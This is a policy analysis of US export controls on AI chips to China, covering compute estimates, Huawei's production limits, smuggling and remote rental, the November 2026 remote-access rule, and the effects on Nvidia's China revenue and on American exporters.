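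The division worked well because the best customers were not the main security concern. In the 2014 survey, American space exporters' top foreign markets were Canada, Japan, France, Britain and Germany. Separate rules for allies can also help AI chip exporters, but they leave open whether to sell to China, which is both a large potential market and the rival.

Everyday products put less pressure on AI chip thresholds than they did on MTOPS, since few people need a data-centre processor at home, though the 2023 limits did catch one of Nvidia's gaming cards. Whether officials should raise a threshold as technology improves also depends on their goal. If they want to keep China from reaching a particular capability, raising the threshold works against that. If they want to preserve a lead, they may be able to raise it, because a fixed threshold becomes stricter over time as the best American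 chips move further above it. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a fixed threshold would double the ratio between the best American chip and the best exportable one every 17 months.

Clustering is a bigger problem for controls on AI chips than it was for controls on computers in the 1990s, because developers already train large models on thousands of linked chips. A limit on each chip's performance therefore also needs a cap on the number exported.

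Encryption is the weakest comparison to AI chips, because competent programmers in any country could write the software and copy it at almost no cost, while advanced chips require scarce factories and machines. AI chips are more like satellites were when only a few countries could build them. The statutory test of foreign availability is also useful for AI chips. China can buy chips from its own companies without American permission, so the open questions are whether those companies can make enough of them and whether the chips are good enough.

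Under the satellite controls, European buyers avoided American parts even though Washington approved nearly every licence application from close partners. They complained that they could not be sure of permission to re-export, and that a licence might add months to a contract. Chip companies could lose allied customers in the same way if licences are slow or unpredictable, even if BIS almost never refuses one.

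## Holding back a rival

Officials who want to hold China back may have different goals. The narrowest is to keep American chips from the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers, which is close to the wording of the 2018 statute. Officials would track this by counting chips in certain laboratories. A broader goal is to limit China's total compute, whoever owns it, which they would track by counting all chips. Some officials care mainly about delaying China's best AI models and would track when those models arrive. Others care about the American lead, measured as the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and the conditions on H200 sales come closest to this goal.

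### How a control can meet one target and miss another

The figures in this example are invented. The United States has 16 million H100-equivalents of compute (one H100-equivalent is as much 8-bit arithmetic as a single Nvidia H100 can do) and adds 10 million over the next year. The rival has 2 million and makes no chips. American officials want to keep all chips from the rival's military, limit the rival's total to 3 million H100-equivalents, prevent any rival company from training a model on more than 200,000 chips at once, and maintain at least the current 8-to-1 lead in compute.

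| Control | Chips reaching the military | Rival's total | Most chips one company can use together | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen buyers, no limit on numbers | 0 | 4.0 million | 500,000 | 6.5 |
| Cap of 500,000 chips, no screening | 5,000 | 2.5 million | 300,000 | 10.4 |
| Ban on sales, rental abroad allowed | 0 | 2.3 million | 300,000 | 11.3 |
| Required | 0 | at most 3.0 million | at most 200,000 | at least 8 |

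Screening keeps chips from the military but achieves none of the other goals. The cap limits the rival's total supply of chips and widens the lead over it, but one company can still buy enough for a very large training run, and nobody checks whether the military is a customer. The ban works best, although a company can still train a large model on rented chips.

The lead also depends on how many chips the United States adds. If it added 24 million instead of 10 million, its lead under the screening policy would rise to 10 to 1, even though the rival had doubled its compute.

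A limit on the quality of each chip is harder to match to any of these targets, because developers can link many slower chips together. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* says the Trump administration reportedly planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best, and argues that the controls don't protect the relative lead in compute. The extra cost of using slower chips may be modest. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares clusters of H200s with clusters of the B300, the top chip in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

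A developer needs 2.25 H200 servers to match the 8-bit arithmetic of one B300 server. At typical rental prices those cost 1.23 times as much. They also need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and about 1.52 times as much electricity. The institute takes servers to be 71% of a cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%, which gives a relative cost of

0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 = 1.45

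According to the institute, a Chinese company with enough H200s could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more. Capping chip performance at the H200's level would therefore make China's best models more expensive, but it probably wouldn't delay them by much unless the number of chips were also limited.

### American and Chinese compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks chips through customs records and production data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checks the Chinese total with two estimates. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing power, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who hadn't seen that figure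 estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million, but admitted that both of them could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

The United States' lead over China is much bigger in new chips than in the existing stock. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. It based China's output on how many processors and how much fast memory Chinese factories could make.

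The range is wide because Blackwell chips, unlike the H200 and Huawei's chips, can do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. The B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The lower figure assumes that American developers stay with 8-bit arithmetic, and the higher one assumes that they take full advantage of 4-bit. When the institute published the estimate in December 2025, it knew of no company that had used the extra speed for training.

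The institute then ran nine scenarios with H200 sales and different levels of Chinese demand. It assumed that Chinese buyers would have a fixed budget plus up to $15 billion in state subsidies, and that they would go on smuggling some Blackwells. Where supply was tight, chips made for China would displace some made for American buyers. Unrestricted sales cut the American lead to between 4.0 and 1.3 times with 8-bit arithmetic, and to between 6.7 and 2.1 times with 4-bit. (The report's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.)

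The lowest figures describe a policy that the United States hasn't adopted. The 50% cap would allow at most about a million H200s, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). That is about four times as much compute as China could make for itself in 2026. If China makes 1 unit of compute and the United States gets 21, selling China another 4 units cuts the American lead from 21 times to 4.2 times (21/5). If every unit sold came out of American supply, the lead would fall to 3.4 times (17/5), which is a steep drop but still far from parity.

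Hardly any H200s have reached China, although BIS approved licences, so the actual gap for 2026 should be closer to the case without exports. But that case also excludes smuggling, while the H200 scenarios include some. Comparing them therefore overstates the effect of legal sales, because part of the difference comes from smuggling that would have happened anyway.

That part could be large. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or about 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. If they did the same in 2026, they would supply more new compute than Huawei, and a 21-fold lead would fall below tenfold even without any legal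 Nvidia sales.

None of this threatens the American lead in absolute terms. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in AI chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly as much compute as all the AI chips physically in China provided at the end of 2025.

### What China can make for itself

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claimed that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025) agreed in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures, but they thought production bottlenecks would keep China behind, and later estimates support their view.

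Individual Chinese chips are still well behind Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute reports that Nvidia's best are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Three months after its launch, Huawei's Ascend 950PR was still behind the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei doesn't plan a chip to match the H200 until the end of 2027, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute also thinks the published specifications overstate how well Huawei's chips perform, because Huawei's software often malfunctions, especially in large clusters.

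Quantity is the bigger problem. The Council on Foreign Relations made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei, including that it would produce 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output came to only a few per cent of Nvidia's computing power. Other estimates are similar or lower:

| Estimate | Comparison | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
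|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | China's output as a share of American production | 1–4% | 1–2% | |
| Council on Foreign Relations, generous case | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | | under 4% | about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory |

Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. The compute in AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia's output grew at that pace for two years, it would rise 6.25-fold. Huawei's share could then drop from 4% to 1% while its own output rose by 56%. The American lead would widen, but China's total compute would still grow.

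The tightest limit on China's AI chip production seems to be high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. If Chinese factories could make 2 million processors a year but only enough memory for 500,000, they could finish only 500,000 chips, and making more processors wouldn't help. This limit matters because processor production is rising. According to one forecast cited by the Institute for Progress, SMIC will make about 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

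*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume in November 2026. Huawei ships this memory under its own name but hasn't said who makes it. China's largest memory company, CXMT, has plenty of money to invest. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier. The company attributed the growth to new capacity and high prices for memory in general, so the figure is weak evidence of how soon it can make the kind that AI chips need.

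Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of the effect of these limits. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### The gap between models

China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its models than in compute. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Stanford University report that found China had nearly closed the gap in quality by the spring of 2026. In March, Stanford found the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If the American model was rated about 1,500, it led by about 40 points, which on Arena's scale means users would prefer it about 56% of the time.

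This result is surprising if compute determines how good a model is. The compute that developers use to train the best models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the Institute for Progress. A developer with less compute should therefore reach a given level later, by about

delay in years = log(compute ratio) / log(5)

A sevenfold disadvantage gives a lag of 1.2 years, a 21-fold disadvantage 1.9 years and a 49-fold disadvantage 2.4 years. The formula assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest training run and use it equally well. Chinese developers could shorten the lag by concentrating their chips on a few models or finding more efficient methods. Arena votes also may not capture the difference between models on long or difficult tasks.

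A country short of compute may build a model as good as its rival's best and still fall behind in ways that model rankings don't measure. It can serve fewer users, support fewer AI companies and try fewer research ideas.

Some Chinese developers complain of a shortage. BestHub's *Six Charts Reveal Where the US Leads and China Holds Advantages* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said the company's problem is chip restrictions, not money. A chief executive may prefer to blame Washington for any shortcomings, so the behavior of Chinese companies is better evidence. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could get enough chips legally. The Institute for Progress reports that DeepSeek also failed to complete a training run after the Chinese government made it use Huawei's chips.

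So the controls have probably raised costs for Chinese developers. It is much harder to say how far they have set back Chinese models, because the two countries would not have had equal compute even without them. American companies spend more. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings, another Washington think tank. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

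If spending alone would have given the United States 4.5 times China's compute, the ratio between Microsoft and Alibaba, the controls would account only for the increase from 4.5 to 7, which by the formula above is worth about three months. If the two countries would otherwise have had equal compute, the controls would account for the whole 1.2 years. The observed gap is the same in both cases. The controls could also have caused some of the difference in spending, since a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to budget for them, so the truth may lie outside this range.

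The Chinese government has also restricted the supply of chips. In 2025 its regulators banned imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell it there. Any resulting shortage of compute in China is at most an indirect effect of American controls.

Timing makes the effect even harder to measure. Developers have used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years, so Chinese companies may still be training on chips they bought before the rules tightened. If so, a small gap in 2026 could grow later. It could also stay small if the shortage has pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan attributed China's focus on efficient models and practical uses of AI partly to limited compute and capital and partly to the government's priorities.

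### Smuggled and rented chips

Controls can leak, meaning restricted users get chips, or the use of them, without a licence. In the best-known early estimate of smuggling, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (CNAS, 2025) put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI gives the 90% range of their model as 20,000 to 800,000. At that scale, smuggled chips could have made up 1% to 30% of the compute China acquired in 2024 for running finished models.

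Part of the evidence came from Chinese online marketplaces, where the researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total compute. It combined two estimates. The first, with a median of about 530,000, used court cases and press investigations into chips that had gone missing outside China. The second, with a median of about 700,000, used the number of sellers inside China and how much each sold.

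The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, although some of those chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips. For the same number of confirmed chips, a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents falls between the others, but the estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model for its count of sales inside China. Trade statistics provide more independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference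 consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The largest prosecution involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The Justice Department has accused several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips through a front company. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages in the indictment suggest they think at least half of the total did. No court has yet tested these allegations. In a smaller case against the company Hao Global, a plea deal covers 1,776 chips that apparently reached China.

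The Megaspeed affair shows how hard it can be to establish the facts even about a known customer. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025. Nvidia counted the company's servers and found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. Press reports suggested that the other 50,000 might have gone to China. Nvidia told Congress that it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating.

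Huang testified about smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Senators questioned him about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he didn't believe she was a spy and that he had shared no sensitive information with her.

Huang told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. Nvidia had good commercial reasons to deny the problem, so his admission makes it hard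 to claim that smuggling is a myth, though it doesn't help in choosing between the estimates of 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such remote use was generally legal until November 2026, and the smuggling estimates exclude it.

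Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, and they don't publish how much of that compute Chinese customers use. The low estimate is about the same as Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute, and the high one is more than four times all the compute inside China.

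### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was the first American attempt to limit this rental. It requires a licence when a foreign data centre provides Chinese companies with "significant" compute, which BIS set at the equivalent of about 750 H200s. That is about 0.3% of the 230,000 Nvidia chips that xAI, a leading American developer, had in its Colossus cluster in June 2025.

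An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites, because BIS adds together the compute of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. That would be of little use for training one large model, but it might be enough to run trained models for separate groups of customers.

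The test still applies after delivery. If a data centre begins renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that party had no part in the original export.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, arguing that they don't pose the same threat to national security. This exemption makes more sense if the target is China's best models, and BIS does describe the purpose as making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced ones. An official trying to limit China's total compute would have no reason for the exemption, because chips used for recommendations add to that total too.

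The separate licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, deals mainly with smuggling. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list, and BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status under American export rules and further licence requirements. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, the exemption for American companies leaves a gap, because the suspects worked for an American firm. However, their alleged front company would probably not have qualified for the exemption.

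Data centres that already rent significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, and at that pace an operator would have to apply by 17 December to get an answer in time. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January, so some will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change it.

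They may also dispute BIS's account of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster considers some of its statements about their legality "contestable". BIS may not have chosen the wording of those statements, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

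The effect of restricting rental depends on how much compute China rents, and estimates vary widely. If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents at home and rents another 670,000, ending all rental would cut the compute available to its companies by 25%. If it rents 9 million, the cut would be 82%. The actual effect should be smaller in either case, because BIS will judge applications case by case and could approve many of them, and smaller rentals need no licence.

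The rule also seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* points out that BIS wrote the rule for data centres abroad and only narrowed its older position on renting. Some customers who lose access in Malaysia or Singapore may move their work to American data centres. Washington could monitor them more easily there, but they could still train their models.

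## Sustaining commercial exports

When export controls block the sale of a chip to China, the American company loses a sale only if nobody else would have bought the chip. That is likely when chips are plentiful, but in a shortage another customer may buy it at the same price. The cost of the controls to exporters therefore depends on market conditions as well as the rules, and on how people define successful exports.

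### Three measures of success

Chip companies and their investors mostly look at revenue. In August 2025 Jensen Huang suggested that China could be a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia that year, "if we were able to address it with competitive products", according to Fortune (2025). People who worry about foreign competitors look at market share, as American satellite makers did when they blamed ITAR for their decline. The Trump administration talks more about standards. It wants foreign developers to use American chips and write software for them, which seems to be what Kessler meant by strengthening the American "technology ecosystem".

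Revenue and market share can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country buys 1 million AI chips one year, 800,000 of them American, and 2 million the next, 1 million of them American. At $25,000 a chip, American revenue rises from $20 billion to $25 billion while the American share falls from 80% to 50%. An official worried about Huawei would be unhappy with the same result that pleased an American chip company.

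Standards are harder to measure, partly because sales figures miss some users. A Chinese developer who rents Nvidia processors in Malaysia is using American technology, but Nvidia's sale of those chips may not appear in its Chinese revenue. The same is true of smuggled chips.

Standards can still affect revenue later. In its August quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) told investors that demand for open-source models, which anyone can download and run, promotes the use of its products. It warned that demand for its products could fall if those models ran mainly on competitors' hardware. Several of the most popular open-source models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. If these companies adapted their models to Huawei's chips first, Nvidia could lose customers in other countries as well as in China.

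### The New York Fed study

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS restricted one of their Chinese customers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the paper and, in February 2025, a revised version. The researchers collected by hand the names of 732 Chinese organisations on three BIS lists: the Entity List, the milder Unverified List for buyers that BIS has been unable to check, and a list of military buyers. They used a commercial database of business relationships to find these organisations' American suppliers.

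They compared each affected supplier with American companies in the same industry and size group that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after. Because BIS listed companies at different times, a simple comparison might use suppliers hit in 2016 as the benchmark for suppliers hit in 2019, even though the first group was still affected. The researchers avoided this by using as benchmarks only companies that had never been affected or had not been affected yet.

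The stock market estimate compares each supplier's actual share price with the price predicted from its usual relationship to the wider market. Over the 20 days after a listing, affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than predicted. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total across the 156 suppliers. The total covers listings from 2010 to 2022 and reflects investors' guesses about future profits, so it is not an annual loss of sales.

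The companies' accounts point the same way:

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar exporters |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employment | Down 6.6% |
| Cash flow | Down by 20% of its average |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No significant change |

Banks also made fewer term loans to these companies and charged them higher interest rates.

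Suppliers cut ties with more Chinese customers than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese companies that were not on the export control lists, and formed at least 60% fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared that more companies would be listed or that unlisted buyers would pass the goods to listed ones.

The affected suppliers did not find replacements within three years, either at home or in friendly countries. American customers made up a larger share of the total only because the total had shrunk. If a supplier has ten customers, four of them American, and loses one in China, its American share rises from 40% to 44% without any new customers. On average, 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers were Chinese. An 8.6% fall in revenue is roughly what one would expect if they had lost most of that business and replaced none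 of it, though the number of customers is only a rough guide to revenue.

The listed Chinese companies coped better. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more, especially those in US-allied countries. American companies therefore lost market share as well as revenue, some of it to companies in allied countries.

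The comparison may overstate the loss to American industry as a whole, because some of the unlisted Chinese customers that affected suppliers dropped may have turned to the American companies in the comparison group. The measured gap would then include sales that moved from one American exporter to another. For the revenue and employment estimates, the researchers left out 17 of the 156 cases, in which the customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. They report that including those cases gives noisier but similar results.

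### Other research on the cost of controls

A loss to exporters doesn't show that a control was a mistake. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, who argue that a dominant country may do best to restrict exports even if this reduces the value of its own companies. In *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman use a model that allows for technology passing from one country to another, and find that broad restrictions on semiconductors could leave the United States better off overall. That result depends on the model's assumptions. The New York Fed study measures what happened to real companies, but it covers only the costs, so its findings are compatible with the model's.

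Evidence from sanctions is more reassuring for exporters, but it probably doesn't apply to China. Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch found that financial sanctions did little harm to German companies. Governments usually impose sanctions on small economies or a few organisations, whose business companies can lose without much harm, whereas China is a major customer for many American technology companies.

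Some sales lost to export controls may never come back. Han, Jiang and Mei found evidence that American controls encouraged Chinese companies to innovate in ways that made them less reliant on American technology, so a supplier that loses a customer for three years may find that the customer no longer needs its products.

### How far the results apply to AI chips

The New York Fed study's financial data end in 2022 and its data on business relationships end in 2023, so it covers little of the period since the AI chip controls began in October 2022. It also examines BIS's listings of individual Chinese companies, which still let American suppliers sell to other Chinese companies. A performance threshold covers every buyer in the country, so one might expect chip controls to cost exporters more.

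For Nvidia, the strength of demand has mattered more than the type of rule. The typical supplier in the study struggled to find other customers, but Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it was short of supply, which means it can sell most of its chips to someone else. It raised its commitments to buy components and factory capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter.

The study is therefore a better guide for the smaller companies that make components and machines for the chip industry. It would become more relevant to Nvidia if the AI boom ended, because Nvidia would then have spare chips but still could not sell its best ones to China.

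### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025. The annual figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* and the half-year figures from its August filing. In both, Nvidia reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters.

| Period | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Total revenue | China's share |
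|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in fiscal 2025, even though BIS had already tightened the controls once. The company could still sell chips designed to fit under the limits. Its China revenue fell the following year, after Washington restricted one of those chips, the H20.

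The table is a poor measure of AI chip sales to China, because a buyer headquartered there may not be the final user and the goods may go elsewhere. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China was $7.9 billion. But Nvidia reported that shipments to China of its Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H200, made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The other $7 billion or so could include gaming processors, or parts that Chinese manufacturers build into machines for customers abroad.

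On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and a charge of $4.5 billion for H20s that it had in stock or had committed to buy. The charge reflects the cost of goods that Nvidia no longer expected to sell, not the revenue it lost. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, which presumably made the leftover chips hard to sell elsewhere.

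The government granted some H20 licences that August. Nvidia earned about $60 million from them, a little over 1% of what the chip had earned in that one quarter before sales stopped.

Nvidia's revenue outside China rose by 86% in fiscal 2026. If its Chinese revenue had grown as fast, it would have reached $46.6 billion, which is fairly close to Huang's $50 billion and $27 billion more than Nvidia received from China. That difference is a rough estimate of the lost revenue, but it assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. If production was already at full capacity, more sales to China would have meant fewer elsewhere, and total revenue would have changed much less. Nobody outside the company can say where between zero and $27 billion the true loss lies.

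Nvidia's growth elsewhere has been far larger than its loss in China. In the first half of fiscal 2027, its Chinese revenue was $1.2 billion lower than a year earlier, while its revenue from American customers was $65 billion higher. The export controls have not stopped Nvidia from thriving in total revenue or in worldwide market share, since Epoch AI put Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The damage is concentrated in China, where Nvidia has lost market share that it may find difficult to recover.

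### The licences that the House committee disclosed

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export control act to release BIS's records of chip licences for China. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

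BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Besides the 75,000 for Alibaba, the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These four companies account for less than a third of the approved chips.

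Baidu, BYD, Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr notes that some approved buyers were added only after they got their licences. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries in some sales.

BIS approved only 26% of the 3.4 million chips that companies requested, but it could hardly have approved them all. The Institute for Progress calculated that the 50% cap would allow at most about a million H200s. The approvals came to nearly 90% of that maximum, although they also covered AMD chips, which have their own caps. The 3.4 million figure is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, because an application is not an order and a company unsure of getting a licence may ask for more than it expects to sell.

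EconoTimes reported that the entries were labelled "Approved, not shipped". This fits Nvidia's account of the early part of the period, since the company had earned nothing from H200 licences when it filed its annual report in early 2026. The label is no longer accurate, because some chips arrived later that year.

### What reached China

The first sizeable deliveries seem to have come in the summer of 2026. According to 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report citing unnamed insiders, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August, and several other Chinese companies expected deliveries soon.

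Sales then rose sharply for one quarter. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the three months to late October and then stopped shipping them.

| Quarter ending | Sales to China of H20 or licensed Hopper chips | Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $39.1 billion |
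| July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | $89.0 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $107.6 billion |
| January 2027 (forecast) | None included | |

In August, Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $108 billion for the October quarter, assuming no data-centre chip sales to China, as it had in February and May. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and sales to China accounted for about a third of the difference. Nvidia has again left China out of its next forecast. This may be caution, as before, rather than a prediction of no sales, but this time Nvidia has also stopped shipping chips there.

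At an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 120,000 H200s, or fewer if the sum includes other equipment. That is at most about 14% of the number BIS had approved by May, but it is still a substantial amount of compute for China. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, is expected to produce the equivalent of 140,000 to 360,000 H100s in 2026. A single quarter's licensed sales may therefore have provided at least a fifth as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year.

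### China's restrictions on buying American chips

Nvidia blamed the Chinese government for most of the unused licences. It wrote in its August filing that the American government had allowed it to ship small amounts of H200s, but that "such sales were restricted by the PRC government". Nvidia had made only a fraction of the permitted shipments, and took a $0.4 billion charge for H200s it had expected to sell. It also paid a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the United States for inspection, and could not pass any of this cost on to its customers.

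Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 in 2025, which helps to explain why the licences granted that August produced so little revenue. They let in the H200 only in small batches, according to the Chinese news report. Officials also put legal pressure on Nvidia by asking whether a company that complies with American export controls is discriminating against Chinese customers, Fortune reports. Nvidia could then face penalties in China for complying with controls that American law requires it to follow.

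Chinese buyers and their government may want different things. Buyers have paid well above the manufacturer's price for smuggled Nvidia chips, which suggests many would buy more H200s if they could. The government has reason to reserve some of that demand for Huawei and other domestic suppliers, even if Chinese AI companies have to use worse chips for a while. Weak sales under licence are therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies have lost interest in Nvidia.

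The number of chips sold is limited by whichever of these four quantities is smallest:

sales = min(chips Washington licenses, chips Beijing admits, chips buyers want, chips Nvidia can supply)

Suppose Washington licenses 880,000 chips, Beijing admits 100,000, buyers want 1.5 million and Nvidia can supply 1 million (the last three figures are invented). Sales would be 100,000, the smallest of the four figures. They would stay at 100,000 if Washington approved all 3.4 million chips that companies applied for, or if it licensed only 500,000. Sales would fall only if it licensed fewer than 100,000.

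A licence can't make anyone buy, so while Beijing admits fewer chips than Washington licenses, small changes in the number licensed affect neither exports to China nor China's compute. Washington can always reduce sales by licensing fewer chips than Beijing admits, but to increase them it would have to persuade Beijing to admit more. Faster or more generous licensing could still raise exports to countries that don't restrict American chips, if Nvidia had the chips to sell.

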